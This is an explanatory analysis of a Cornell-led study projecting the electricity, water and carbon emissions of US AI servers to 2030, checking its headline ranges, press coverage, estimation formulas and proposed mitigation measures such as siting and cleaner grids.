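# The Cornell-led projection of the energy, water and carbon footprint of US AI servers to 2030

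## What the study projected and how to read its figures

*Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers in the USA*, published in *Nature Sustainability* on 10 November 2025, projects the electricity use, water use and greenhouse gas emissions of US AI servers up to 2030. AI servers are computers with specialised chips for training or running AI models. They sit in data centres and use a lot of electricity, which becomes heat that cooling systems must remove, often by evaporating water. Fengqi You, a professor of energy systems engineering at Cornell, led the project, and Tianqi Xiao, a doctoral student, is the first author. Their co-authors work at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, Oxford, Concordia University in Montreal and two institutions in Milan. This account draws on material about the study published by the researchers' institutions,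 press reporting and later papers.

According to Cornell's press release, *‘Roadmap’ shows the environmental impact of AI data center boom* (2025), the team spent three years compiling financial, marketing and manufacturing data on the AI industry. It combined these with local data on power, water and climate to produce a state-by-state estimate. Fengqi You said the industrial data were the hard part because companies do not report everything, and that the team used AI to fill some of the gaps.

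The projection covers only AI servers, not the ordinary servers in data centres that run websites, email and company databases. News reports often omit this distinction. *3-year study maps CO2 spikes from AI data center boom* (Marshall, 2025), for example, attributed the projected emissions to US data centres in general.

### The headline ranges

Oxford's Environmental Change Institute published the three main ranges together. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is a billion kilowatt-hours, and CO2e is the amount of carbon dioxide that would have the same warming effect as all the greenhouse gases emitted.

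| Quantity per year | Low end | High end | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 220 | 532 | 2.4 |
| Emissions (million metric tons CO2e) | 24 | 44 | 1.8 |
| Water (million cubic metres) | 731 | 1,125 | 1.5 |
| Water (billion US gallons) | 193 | 297 | 1.5 |

The ends of these ranges come from scenarios, which are projections that hold if a stated set of assumptions holds. The scenarios carry no probabilities, so the ranges are not confidence intervals and their midpoints are not best guesses. According to The Next Web's *How many cars' worth of CO2 will US data centres really emit?*, the team ran five demand scenarios, from a restrained AI build-out to a frenzied one. The team appears to have varied the speed at which the electricity grid gets cleaner separately. According to KTH's *AI servers could use ten percent of U.S. electricity by 2030* (2025), a faster shift to clean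 power lowers emissions by over 15 percent and a slower one raises them by about 20 percent.

The water figures need more explanation because "water use" can mean several things. Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, separates direct use, at the data centre, from indirect use, in generating its electricity. Direct use is mostly cooling. In a common design, warm water falls through a tower as air blows upward, and some of the water evaporates, carrying the heat away. Indirect use includes water for cooling coal, gas and nuclear plants and evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs.

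Water withdrawal is all the water taken from a river or aquifer, while consumption is the part that does not come back. A power plant that passes river water through its condensers and returns nearly all of it withdraws a lot of water but consumes little, while a cooling tower consumes much of what it takes in.

KTH used the verb "consume" for the 731 to 1,125 million cubic metres, which suggests the figures measure water consumed rather than withdrawn. None of the universities split the total into direct and indirect water. It must include both, since Cornell credits part of the possible water savings to a cleaner grid, which would not reduce the water used in cooling towers. The narrow range gives little reason for confidence in the estimate. In a worked US example, Masanet found that the design choices visible in published studies could change a water estimate roughly 24-fold. The study's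 1.5-fold range mainly reflects different projected amounts of AI, all modelled using one team's choices.

### Cars, people and a tenth of the country's electricity

Cornell compared the projected emissions to those of 5 to 10 million extra cars, and the comparison is sound. Bisnow's *Data Center Owners Set Ambitious Climate Targets. Emissions Are Skyrocketing Instead* uses US Environmental Protection Agency estimates to equate 11 million metric tons with 2.5 million cars, or 4.4 tons per car per year. At that rate, 24 to 44 million tons equals the emissions of 5.5 to 10 million cars.

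The comparison of the servers' water use with the household use of 6 to 10 million Americans is also arithmetically sound. It implies 81 to 88 gallons per person per day, which is ordinary for home use in the United States. But households return most of their indoor water through the sewers, while evaporated cooling water is lost to the local supply, so servers would drain that supply more than households that use the same amount.

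The unit in that comparison is people, not households, and the equivalent number of households is much smaller. *Position: Sustainable Open-Source AI Requires Tracking the Cumulative Footprint of Derivatives* (2026) equates 300,000 gallons a day with about 1,000 households, or 300 gallons per household. At that rate, the study's range corresponds to about 1.8 to 2.7 million households.

Only the ten-percent claim fails. Oxford and KTH both wrote that AI servers could use up to 10 percent of the electricity that the United States uses now. Two published figures give an estimate of that national total. Fortune (2026) reported that the Energy Information Administration, the government's energy statistics agency, put the US power industry's carbon emissions at about 1,485 million metric tons in 2025. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and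 colleagues, 2026) gives the national average for grid carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour supplied, as 369 grams. Dividing the emissions by the carbon intensity gives a total of roughly 4,000 TWh.

Of that total, 220 TWh is 5.5 percent and 532 TWh is about 13 percent. For 532 TWh to be a tenth, the country would have to use 5,320 TWh. The 4,000 TWh figure is rough because the two inputs may not describe the same year, but it is not wrong by a third. An upper value near 400 TWh would fit the ten percent claim, so the claim may refer to one of the middle scenarios, but neither university shows its calculation. KTH's other comparison, with Germany's yearly electricity use of around 500 TWh, is much more accurate. The share is better stated as "about 5 to 13 percent of current use".

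### The carbon figures look too small for the electricity

The emissions and electricity ranges are hard to reconcile. If the low ends belong to the same scenario, 24 million metric tons from 220 TWh is 0.11 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. Pairing the high ends, 44 million tons and 532 TWh, gives 0.08. The US average is 0.37, so on today's grid 220 to 532 TWh would cause 81 to 196 million tons.

The problem with the figures remains even if the ends of the emissions and electricity ranges don't correspond, because the highest emissions divided by the lowest electricity use is still only 0.20.

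Existing data centres do not run on unusually clean power either. *Study estimates magnitude of US data center pollution as climate talks unveil* (Borenstein and McDermott, 2026) reported a Harvard estimate that 403 of the largest US data centres used 82 TWh and produced 25.7 million metric tons of emissions over the year to April 2025, or 0.31 kilograms per kilowatt-hour. An earlier version of the same research, by Guidi and colleagues, put the centres' carbon intensity at about 0.56 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, 52 percent above the national average. The two estimates differ widely, but even the lower one is nearly three times the higher of the Cornell ratios.

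One possible explanation is that the study assumes a much cleaner grid by 2030. According to Cornell's release, about 11 million tons of emissions remain in the ambitious high-renewables scenario, and cancelling them would take roughly 28 gigawatts of wind or 43 gigawatts of solar capacity. Over a year, US wind farms typically produce a bit over a third of what they would at full power, and solar farms about a quarter, so either option would supply some 90 TWh. If 90 TWh of clean power cancels 11 million tons, the power it replaces must emit about 0.12 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, a third of today's average. The modelled grid therefore seems very clean, at least in the best case.

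But this explanation doesn't account for the ordinary scenarios, which would need carbon intensities of 0.11 and 0.08, lower than the grid's in the study's high-renewables case. That would make sense only if the servers in those scenarios were in places with exceptionally clean power, and the Cornell-led team argues that they are not.

The other explanation is that the electricity range describes 2030 while the carbon range is a yearly average over the whole period. Demand rises steeply in these scenarios, so average annual emissions would be far lower than those in the final year. The wording allows both readings. PEESE, the Cornell laboratory behind the study, describes the carbon and water on its page about the study as amounts "per year by 2030". Marshall wrote that the emissions would enter the atmosphere annually "through the end of the decade". The caption of a chart from the study,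 reprinted by the electronics trade site EEPower, shows that the team calculated energy and emissions from 2024 to 2030, so it could have calculated an average.

A toy calculation shows how well averaging could work. Suppose that AI servers used 50 TWh in 2024 and that their use grew by a constant percentage each year, to 220 TWh in one case and 532 TWh in the other. Suppose also that the grid went in a straight line from 0.37 kilograms per kilowatt-hour in 2024 to 0.12 in 2030. Then:

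- emissions in 2030 itself would be 26 and 64 million tons;
- the yearly average from 2024 to 2030 would be 24 and 41 million tons.

The averages are close to the published 24 and 44, but the match depends on a starting value of 50 TWh, which is a guess and not the study's figure. Starting from 30 TWh gives averages of 19 and 34. The spread between scenarios is stronger evidence that the published figures are averages. Electricity use in the top scenario is 2.4 times that in the bottom one, and emissions in 2030 should differ by about as much if both scenarios share a grid, yet the published emissions differ by only 1.8 times. Averaging narrows the gap because every scenario starts from the same servers in 2024. The water range is narrower still, which also suggests averaging, though averaging accounts for only part of the narrowing.

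Averaging alone does not fully explain the figures, however. If the grid stays as it is today, the same toy calculation gives averages of 44 and 81 million tons. Most likely, the figures are yearly averages and the modelled grid also gets much cleaner over the period.

The universities' statements give the ranges as annual amounts and specify that the electricity figure is for 2030. They don't specify whether the carbon and water figures are for 2030 or for an average year, which scenario each end of a range belongs to, or how clean the grid is in each scenario. Until someone checks the carbon figure against the study's yearly data, the safe wording is "24 to 44 million metric tons a year". Writing "in 2030" could understate the top scenario for that year by about a third, if the toy calculation is roughly right. Dividing the carbon range by the electricity range is also not a reliable way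 to get the study's carbon intensity, because the two ranges may not cover the same year or scenarios.

The real grid may not get that clean, and the news since publication has been poor. A *Financial Times* analysis of 60 large planned data centres, which appeared in Arabic as Al Bayan's *US data centre emissions equal 24 million cars a year* (2026), found that three quarters of the utilities serving them were planning or building new gas plants, and that a third of the utilities with coal plants had postponed closures. Fortune reported 99 proposed gas plants for data centres that could together emit about 318 million tons a year, though developers may never build many of them. In *Climate Divide Data Centers*, the German research institute Öko-Institut expects the carbon footprints of US data centres to worsen by 2030 while those of data centres in most of the world improve. If the projection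 does assume a grid with a third of today's carbon intensity, its emissions figures are probably too low for the amount of electricity it projects.

### How the numbers travelled

The laboratory lists coverage of the study by NPR, *The New York Times*, *WIRED*, *New Scientist* and *The Guardian*, among others. Some reports gave only the top of each range. For example, Inside Climate News' *‘It’s Not Too Late’*, which has a useful interview with Fengqi You, compared the yearly emissions to those of 10 million cars and the water use to that of 10 million people.

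The most common error was counting households instead of people, which inflates the water figure more than threefold. The local news site FingerLakes1, in *AI data centers could drain U.S. power and water* (2025), compared the water use to that of "10 million U.S. households" and credited Cornell's own news service. Gupta (2025), in *Current AI growth to emit CO2 of 1 crore cars, consume water*, makes the same error in the headline (a crore is 10 million). EEPower made it too, and also attributed the carbon comparison to a different document, the *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*.

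Errors about the study also appear in academic writing. Patel, Mahalingam and Patel (2025), in *The Environmental Impact of AI Servers and Sustainable Solutions*, a course paper from Rutgers University, repeat the study's figure of 24 to 44 million tons but credit it to another paper. Their reference list includes the *Nature Sustainability* article, but with the wrong authors and title. They attribute the range to differences in the grid, but it comes mainly from differences in the amount of AI. They also write that AI servers will consume 200 to 300 billion gallons of water a year "between 2024 and 2030". This looks like a rounded version of the Cornell water range, and would support reading that range as an average. But they cite Barringer's *Thirsty for power and water, AI-crunching data centers sprout across the West*, an article from April 2025, seven months before the study came out.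 Because their sourcing is unreliable, the phrase is weak evidence for that reading.

In August 2026, The Next Web mistakenly corrected headlines saying that planned US data centres would produce as much carbon dioxide as 24 million cars. On 18 August it called the figure a misreading of the Cornell study and guessed that someone had confused 24 million tonnes with 24 million cars. It was right that Cornell's figure is 5 to 10 million cars, but the 24 million came from a *Financial Times* analysis of 60 planned data centres. CNET's *Planned US Data Centers Set to Produce 24M Cars’ Worth Of Carbon* had almost the same headline as the one The Next Web criticised, and Jalopnik's *Analysis Shows All Those Data Centers Under Construction Will Output As Much* (2026) traced the number through CNET to the *Financial Times*. The newspaper's analysis, quoted in OODA Loop's *Big Tech’s data centre boom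 poised to drive up carbon emissions*, put the centres' emissions at 101.5 million tonnes a year once fully operational. That is 4.2 tonnes per car, so 24 million cars is a fair conversion. Jonathan Koomey, an energy researcher, called the estimate a "reasonable ballpark".

The Next Web was wrong to call Cornell's headline number a worst case for policy, since the same article reports that emissions would climb by a fifth if renewables stayed expensive.

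The two estimates differ mostly in their assumptions about the power grid. The *Financial Times* used the most recent snapshot of US power generation. At the national average of 369 grams per kilowatt-hour, its figure of 101.5 million tonnes corresponds to about 275 TWh. That electricity use is near the bottom of Cornell's range, but the emissions are more than twice the top of Cornell's carbon range.

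## How the estimate is built and which assumptions to test

An estimate of this kind multiplies a series of quantities, so an error in any of them carries through to the result. The analyst projects how many AI servers companies will install, calculates how much electricity they will draw, and adds what the cooling and power equipment will use. The analyst then divides the load among the states and multiplies each state's share by the water use and carbon emissions per kilowatt-hour there. The grid factor on which the *Financial Times* and the Cornell-led team differed enters only at this last step.

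### From servers to electricity

Companies do not publish how many AI servers they run, so the team had to infer the number. In Cornell's release, Fengqi You did not specify which data gaps the team filled with AI or how it checked the AI's output. Seven months later, he told Tech Wire Asia (2026) that "we cannot manage what companies do not disclose" when commenting on another group's report about data centres.

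An analyst can estimate the servers' annual electricity use by multiplying their number by their average power draw and the hours in a year. For example, a million servers averaging 10 kilowatts each (invented numbers) would use about 88 TWh. The study's 220 to 532 TWh is equivalent to a constant draw of 25 to 61 gigawatts. The estimated average draw depends on assumptions about how heavily the chips are used and how much power future chips will need. The universities' releases don't include these assumptions or the server counts.

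The journal article apparently documents this step much better. Masanet scored 31 studies of data centre water use and gave the article the top mark for both stating and justifying its electricity demand.

The next step adds the electricity that does no computing. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, every kilowatt-hour of computing requires another 0.2 for overhead such as cooling and power conversion. In the studies Masanet reviewed, the US average PUE for 2030 ranges from 1.75 down to 1.04, the Cornell-led study's figure. That figure assumes a large shift to advanced liquid cooling, so it probably belongs to one of the study's more efficient cases. The universities did not specify whether the 220 to 532 TWh includes this overhead. If it doesn't, including it would raise the total by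 4% at a PUE of 1.04 and by 20% at 1.2.

### Placing the servers

The team then assigned the load to states. According to Inside Climate News, the team projects that Northern Virginia will remain the main location for data centre construction through 2030, but neither that article nor the release gives each state's share. These shares matter because the same server can cause several times more emissions in one state than in another.

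Even with the right shares, a state's average may not describe the power that its data centres use. Guidi and colleagues found that the carbon intensity of large data centres was 52 percent above the national average, which would suggest that average factors are too low, but the later Harvard estimate of 0.31 kilograms per kilowatt-hour overall, slightly below the national average, is more plausible. Guidi and colleagues also found that fossil fuels supplied almost 60 percent of the electricity, which is about the national share. For both of their findings to be true, each fossil-fuelled kilowatt-hour would have to emit about 0.93 kilograms. A coal plant emits roughly 1 kilogram and a gas plant roughly 0.4, so nearly all of that fossil power would have to come from coal, which seems unlikely. On this evidence, average factors are a reasonable starting point for existing data centres. They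 will be less accurate for new ones that build their own gas plants, because an on-site plant's carbon emissions and water use can differ from the local grid's.

### The water and carbon formulas

Masanet gives the general formula for water:

**water = computing electricity × WUE + computing electricity × PUE × energy water intensity factor**

Direct water use is computing electricity multiplied by water usage effectiveness (WUE), the litres of water used on site per kilowatt-hour of that electricity. Indirect water use is the data centre's total electricity multiplied by the energy water intensity factor, the litres used in generating each kilowatt-hour. Total electricity is computing electricity multiplied by power usage effectiveness (PUE). The analyst calculates direct and indirect water use for every region, type of data centre and period, then adds up the results.

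In an example with invented numbers, a data centre's computers use 100 million kilowatt-hours a year, its WUE is 1, its PUE is 1.2, and the local energy water intensity factor is 2.

- Direct use is 100 million × 1 = 100 million litres.
- Total electricity is 100 million × 1.2 = 120 million kilowatt-hours.
- Indirect use is 120 million × 2 = 240 million litres.
- The total is 340 million litres, of which the site itself uses less than a third.

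The carbon formula is simpler:

**emissions = computing electricity × PUE × grid carbon intensity**

The on-site term is zero unless the data centre burns fuel itself. If the grid in the example emits 0.4 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, the data centre causes 48,000 metric tons of emissions a year. If the grid's carbon intensity then halves while computing triples, emissions rise to 72,000 metric tons. Fengqi You makes the same point in the Cornell release, that total emissions can grow even as each kilowatt-hour gets cleaner.

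Both terms of the water formula have to measure the same thing, either withdrawal or consumption. Published factors for non-hydroelectric power plants reach more than 200 litres per kilowatt-hour for withdrawal but stay below 5 for consumption, so mixing the two could make an estimate badly wrong. The study seems to avoid this error, since Masanet lists its WUE as a consumption figure. This also suggests that the headline water range measures consumption.

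The WUE and PUE values also have to be for the same type of cooling system, because both depend on it. Traditionally, cooling towers used less electricity but a lot of water, while dry coolers, which blow outside air over a closed circuit, used more electricity but little water. An analyst who combines a low PUE from one building with a low WUE from another can describe a data centre that nobody could build.

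The study pairs its PUE of 1.04 with a WUE of 0.22, which is also the lowest among the US averages for 2030. Liquid-cooled chips make that combination possible. If the liquid can enter the racks at 45°C, outside air of up to about 40°C can cool it without a chiller or evaporation, and most places are cooler than that most of the time. Masanet accepts that the two values are consistent with each other. It is uncertain how many of the servers running in 2030 will have this kind of cooling.

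A smaller problem is that PUE depends on where operators measure computing electricity. If they measure it before it passes through the building's transformers and power distribution units, the losses in that equipment count as computing and PUE looks better than it is. Some WUE figures count the water a site takes in without subtracting what it discharges. None of the 31 studies specified which version of either measure it used.

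Neither the formula nor any of the 31 studies includes the water for the initial filling of closed cooling circuits. The omission is harmless, since by Masanet's estimate, filling the chilled-water loop of a large 100-megawatt data centre takes about as much water as three to eight American homes use indoors in a year.

### Which inputs matter most

Masanet showed how much the choice of inputs can change an estimate by running the highest and lowest values from published US studies through the formula for 2030. The case covers all US data centres, not only AI servers. Computing demand is 295 or 612 TWh, from two scenarios by EPRI, the power industry's research institute. On-site water consumption is 66 billion litres with the lower demand and a WUE of 0.22, and 1.5 trillion litres, more than 20 times as much, with the higher demand and a WUE of 2.5.

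Indirect water adds to both the low and high cases. The total is about 0.4 trillion litres for the low case with the lowest PUE and energy water intensity factor, and about 9.7 trillion litres for the high case with the highest values of both. This is the roughly 24-fold spread that Masanet reports.

The formula also shows which inputs account for the gap between the low and high estimates. The table shows the effect of raising each input from Masanet's low value to the high one, first with the other three inputs low and then with them high.

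| Input | Low | High | Total rises by (others low) | Total rises by (others high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy water intensity factor (litres/kWh) | 1.11 | 7.6 | 5.9 times | 3.6 times |
| WUE (litres/kWh) | 0.22 | 2.5 | 2.7 times | 1.2 times |
| Computing electricity (TWh) | 295 | 612 | 2.1 times | 2.1 times |
| PUE | 1.04 | 1.75 | 1.6 times | 1.5 times |

The factor for power plants matters most in both columns, so a national total like the study's depends more on assumptions about electricity generation than on assumptions about cooling. Public arguments about data centres and water are mostly about cooling, and WUE is the number to check for the town that supplies the cooling water.

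The 24-fold spread shows how much published values differ, and I would not read it as the real uncertainty about 2030. The high values of WUE, PUE and the energy water intensity factor all come from the same two studies, a 2025 forecast by Jha and colleagues and a 2016 government-laboratory report it drew on. The high intensity factor, 7.6, is based on power plant data from 1995 to 2000, so a careful analyst today would have little reason to choose it.

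### Reservoir evaporation

Much of the disagreement about the energy water intensity factor comes from hydropower. Water evaporates from the reservoir behind a dam, and analysts have to decide how much of that evaporation to attribute to electricity. They can count all of it (the gross method) or subtract what the land and river would have lost without the dam (the net method). Many reservoirs also serve irrigation, flood control and recreation, so analysts then have to decide whether to attribute all the evaporation they counted to electricity or divide it among the uses.

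For the same US dams and weather, the gross method gives 84 litres per kilowatt-hour when all the evaporation is attributed to electricity, while the net method gives 4.32 when the evaporation is shared equally among the dams' uses.

Hydropower supplies only about 6 percent of US electricity, but the water use assumed for it has a large effect on the national average. Assuming 84 litres per kilowatt-hour of hydropower adds about 5 litres to the average kilowatt-hour, while assuming 4.32 adds about a quarter of a litre. Masanet's low factor of 1.11 excludes hydropower, and adding 5 litres to it would close most of the gap to 7.6.

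Masanet gave the Cornell-led study the lowest mark for explaining its hydropower accounting, so readers have to guess the method from the results. Dividing the low end of the water range by the low end of the electricity range gives 3.3 litres per kilowatt-hour, and dividing the high ends gives 2.1. Ordinary cooling and power plants could account for these figures with little contribution from reservoirs.

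But the water range may be a yearly average, like the carbon range. Gizmodo reported the carbon figures as amounts per year "between 2024 and 2030", which fits that reading. In the earlier toy calculation, where AI servers start from 50 TWh in 2024, electricity use over the period averages about 118 TWh a year in the low case and 219 TWh in the high case. Dividing the low and high ends of the water range by those averages gives 6.2 and 5.1 litres per kilowatt-hour. Even with the highest WUE in Masanet's case, 2.5, power generation would have to account for the remaining 3.7 and 2.6 litres, which is hard to reach without a large allowance for reservoir evaporation.

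If the published water figures are averages, a good part of them is probably evaporation from reservoirs, and a different accounting convention could shrink them considerably. I would test this assumption first. It also affects comparisons between states, because the convention changes the factor enormously in some grid regions and hardly at all in others.

### How the study scored in Masanet's review

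Masanet scored each study from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong) against 14 practices, some of which have several parts.

| Practice | This study | Average of all studies |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear scope | 2 | 2.5 |
| 2. Defined water terms | 1 | 1.9 |
| 3. Consistent water terms | 1 | 1.7 |
| 4. Disclosure of demand, WUE, PUE and energy water intensity | 3 on all four | 1.8 to 2.2 |
| 5. Justification of the same four inputs | 3 on all four | 1.4 to 1.8 |
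| 6. Explanation of hydropower accounting | 1 | 1.2 |
| 7. Treatment of uncertainty | 3 | 2.1 |
| 8. Fit of WUE, PUE and energy water intensity to place, period and technology | 3 on all three | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| 9. Replicability | 3 | 2.1 |
| 10. Detailed breakdown of results | 1 | 2.2 |
| 11. Peer review | 3 | 2.0 |
| 12. Discussion of limitations | 3 | 1.7 |
| 13. Suggestions for future work | 3 | 1.5 |
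| 14. Valid comparisons | Not scored | 1.6 |

The study was the only one of the 31 to get a 3 for every input under both justification and fit, the areas where the field as a whole did worst. Its low marks are mostly for presentation. Masanet counted 60 uses of the vague term "footprint" in its main text, against two of the precise term "consumption". "Footprint" is a poor substitute because, strictly, a water footprint also includes the water used to manufacture the equipment.

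The score of 1 for the breakdown of results matters more in practice. Under Masanet's rubric, a 1 means that the study reports only combined results, so the article, like the press releases, doesn't separate direct from indirect water use. The score of 3 for replicability partly makes up for this, because anyone who runs the article's inputs through the formula should be able to separate the two and also try another hydropower factor.

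Two of the top marks need qualifying. A study could earn a 3 for uncertainty by presenting scenarios or upper and lower values, even if they left out the inputs that matter most. The 3 for the fit of the energy water intensity factors is surprising, given how old the data are. According to Masanet's supplement, the data on fossil and nuclear plants are 13 to 37 years older than the years to which the study applied them, which for a projection covering 2024 to 2030 means data from about 1993 to 2011. Perhaps the study earned the mark because its mix of power plants changes over the period, even though the water use of each type of plant does not. Masanet's reasons for each score are in a spreadsheet that accompanies the review.

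The fourteenth practice concerns comparisons with everyday water use. The study has no score for it, presumably because the comparison with 6 to 10 million Americans comes from Cornell's release and not from the article. That comparison would not have scored well, because it sets the water servers consume against the water delivered to homes. Masanet uses a nearly identical comparison between data centres and homes as an example of what to avoid. If households returned only half of the water delivered to them, the servers would consume as much water as 12 to 20 million people do. The servers' total also includes water used at power plants, while the household figure excludes the water used to generate the household's electricity.

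## How to judge the proposed ways to cut the footprint

The Cornell-led team examined three ways to shrink the footprint: running data centres more efficiently, cleaning up the grid faster and building in better places. The universities' releases and EEPower give these effects:

| Measure | Carbon | Water |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient data centres | up to 11% less | up to 32% less |
| Faster shift to clean power | over 15% less | no figure |
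| Slower shift to clean power | about 20% more | no figure |
| Better locations | no figure | 52% less, together with better cooling |
| All three measures | up to 73% less | up to 86% less |

The last row uses a different baseline from the grid rows. Cornell's release compares the combined cuts "with worst-case scenarios", while the grid effects are changes from a middle case.

### More efficient data centres

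Efficiency cuts carbon the least, but it is the easiest measure to check because EEPower lists the saving from each part. Lowering PUE, the ratio of total electricity to the electricity used for computing, to best practice saves 7 percent of the energy. Advanced liquid cooling saves 1.7 percent. Better use of servers saves 5.5 percent, since idle servers still draw power and a company that keeps its servers busy needs fewer of them.

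Those savings add up to 14.2 percent, but the published maximum is 12 percent. Part of the difference arises because each cut applies only to what the others leave. Multiplying the remaining shares gives 0.93 × 0.983 × 0.945 = 0.864, a cut of 13.6 percent, which is still too high. Leaving out liquid cooling gives 0.93 × 0.945 = 0.879, which matches the published 12 percent. Liquid cooling works partly by lowering PUE, so the 7 percent saving probably already includes its effect.

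The universities' figures seem to disagree. Cornell credits technologies such as liquid cooling and better server use with removing 7 percent of the carbon, while Oxford's Environmental Change Institute gives energy savings of up to 12 percent. Combining the savings from liquid cooling and better server use alone gives 7 percent, so Oxford's figure most likely includes the other improvements in PUE as well.

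The 32 percent cut in water use is harder to achieve than it looks. Grist, which interviewed Fengqi You, reports that power generation can account for more than 70 percent of a data centre's water consumption. If the share is 70 percent, using 12 percent less electricity cuts total water consumption by only about 8 percent. The other 24 percentage points have to come from water used on site, which would need to fall by about four-fifths. New buildings with liquid cooling could achieve that, but the fleet as a whole would do so only if nearly all servers had such cooling by 2030.

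### A cleaner grid

The team projected the future power supply with ReEDS, a US government model that finds the cheapest mix of power plants and transmission lines that would meet demand. The best and worst cases are ready-made ReEDS scenarios with low and high renewable energy costs. When wind and solar are cheap, the projected grid includes more of them and the servers' emissions fall.

These cases test the effect of different wind and solar prices, so they are a poor guide to what happens when a government obstructs renewables or data centres burn their own gas. Both are now happening in the United States.

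President Trump signed a law that phases out tax credits for wind and solar, according to Environmental Health News' *Surging A.I. power use derails Big Tech's 2030 net-zero promises*. Losing these credits raises developers' costs and pushes the country towards the high-cost case. The universities do not mention whether any modelled case includes the law. Inside Climate News reported that the president was also gutting renewable energy projects and promoting coal and gas.

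US fossil fuel emissions rose 2.4 percent in 2025, and the research firm Rhodium Group attributed part of the rise to AI, as Fortune (2026) reported in March. New gas plants take about 30 years to recover their cost, so their owners will want to run them long after 2030.

Gas plants on data-centre sites are the bigger problem for the projection. The 99 proposed plants behind the 318 million ton estimate have a combined capacity of 126 gigawatts, according to Fortune. Developers like them because the plants don't need approval from utilities or grid operators. At 60 percent of capacity, the rate used in the estimate, they would generate about 660 TWh a year, more than all US AI servers use in the study's highest scenario. They would emit about 0.48 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, 30 percent more than the national average. Many would be single-cycle plants because the more efficient combined-cycle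 turbines have a backlog of several years.

Even a fifth of this capacity would emit about 64 million tons a year, well above the top of the study's range.

The increase could therefore exceed 20 percent. The middle case probably already assumes a much cleaner grid, and in the earlier toy calculation, keeping today's grid nearly doubled average emissions. Based on the evidence from 2026, the slower shift is a better default than the middle case, though even the slower shift may be optimistic.

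### Better locations

A server's location determines which power plants supply it, how much water those plants use and how scarce water is nearby. Fengqi You told Grist that the best states are those with enough "dry renewables", meaning wind and solar, which use hardly any water. The team recommends Texas, Montana, Nebraska and South Dakota. Its first choice is West Texas, which is very dry but has a lot of wind power, few people and some groundwater for cooling. Grist reported that location could change a data centre's combined footprint by a factor of up to 100.

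Most of the Pacific Northwest scores worse because it relies on hydropower, which is low in carbon but loses water through evaporation from reservoirs. This score depends on how the team counted that evaporation, which is the least well explained part of its water estimate. The counting method could also account for much of the 52 percent water saving. Oregon ranks second, after Virginia, in the study's projection of where companies will build, as listed in the Miami Herald's *AI data centers could be coming to a city near you*. Moving servers out of Oregon saves a lot of water if reservoir evaporation is counted in full, but much less otherwise.

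The carbon saved by moving a data centre depends on which power plants increase their output to supply it. A windy state can have a low average carbon intensity, but its wind farms already produce whatever the wind allows, so gas and coal plants often have to supply the extra power. *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion* (Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber, 2026) uses estimates of these marginal emissions for 13 US electricity regions. They range from 0.41 to 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour, so moving a data centre from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut its emissions by 39 percent, which is useful but far less than a factor of 100.

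The marginal figures describe the 2023 grid, and they would be too pessimistic for a data centre whose owner pays for new wind farms nearby. The siting advice is therefore to build both data centres and new clean power in these states. In Cornell's release, Fengqi You calls for speeding up clean energy where AI computing is expanding.

So far companies have followed the study's advice on where to build but not its advice to use low-carbon power. Amazon is developing an 8,000-acre site in Pecos County, West Texas, in the region the study ranks best, and Chevron is building a gas plant for a Microsoft data centre about 30 miles away. According to regulatory filings cited by Fortune, the gas plants for the two sites could together emit up to 45 million metric tons a year, slightly more than the study's highest figure for all AI servers in the country. Amazon says it is looking at solar power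 and batteries for its site.

The other three states, Nebraska, South Dakota and Montana, have about 70 of the country's more than 4,200 data centres. Fengqi You attributes this to state policy and infrastructure, and thinks states could change it by trying to attract the industry. Nebraska is sixth in the study's projected order, but Montana and South Dakota are not among the 24 states that the Miami Herald lists. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues used data that include sites announced up to March 2026. None of the three states is among the ten with the most capacity expected by 2030 in those data, which put Texas first and Virginia second.

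Northern Virginia attracts data centres with its tax breaks, fibre networks and closeness to federal agencies. Becher (2025), in *Are We Building AI Data Centers in the Wrong Places?*, adds that established cloud computing hubs draw in more data centres. NYU Tandon's *Inside the Urban Machine* reports that 97.5 percent of 4,283 US data centres are in or around cities and towns. Being near a city may matter less for new projects. Hernandez-Cortes and colleagues found that the average population density around planned sites is about a quarter of that around sites opened between 2010 and 2023. Companies are evidently willing to build far from cities, at least in Texas.

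Texas has its own limits. By August 2026 its grid operator, ERCOT, had requests for 474 gigawatts of new connections, about 90 percent of them for data centres, according to Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). The capacity requested for data centres is seven times the average draw of all US AI servers in the study's highest scenario, so much of it must be speculative. Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centres in the queue and paused approvals until the audit was complete. Walton reported in *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause* (2026) that ERCOT then delayed the first round of reviews under its new connection rules, including a study of the transmission lines those projects would need.

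About 300 large data centres faced possible delays under the Texas governor's pause on approvals, with many other projects outside the order (KERA News, *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals*, 2026). ERCOT aimed to finish the governor's data-centre audit by December (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December*, 2026). The state's environmental regulators resumed reviewing data-centre permits in November (Scripps News, *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*, 2026). Delays in connecting to the grid are also one reason developers build their own gas plants, so a long queue in Texas could undo the carbon benefit of building there.

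Fengqi You told Inside Climate News that Texas, Montana and Nebraska have enough water, but a good score for a state or region does not guarantee that a particular town or aquifer can supply a large data centre. According to EEPower, the researchers accept that grid congestion, public health and other local factors may limit what their measures achieve.

### What the 73 and 86 percent mean

The cuts from the three measures can't be added together, because the measures overlap. If servers move to a state with little fossil power, cleaning up that state's grid removes less carbon. For water, the 52 percent cut from location and the 32 percent cut from efficiency add up to 84 percent, close to the 86 percent for all three measures combined, but both include better cooling. Compounding the two cuts gives only 67 percent, and even that counts the cooling twice. The rest of the 86 percent must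 come from the cleaner grid and from a worse starting point.

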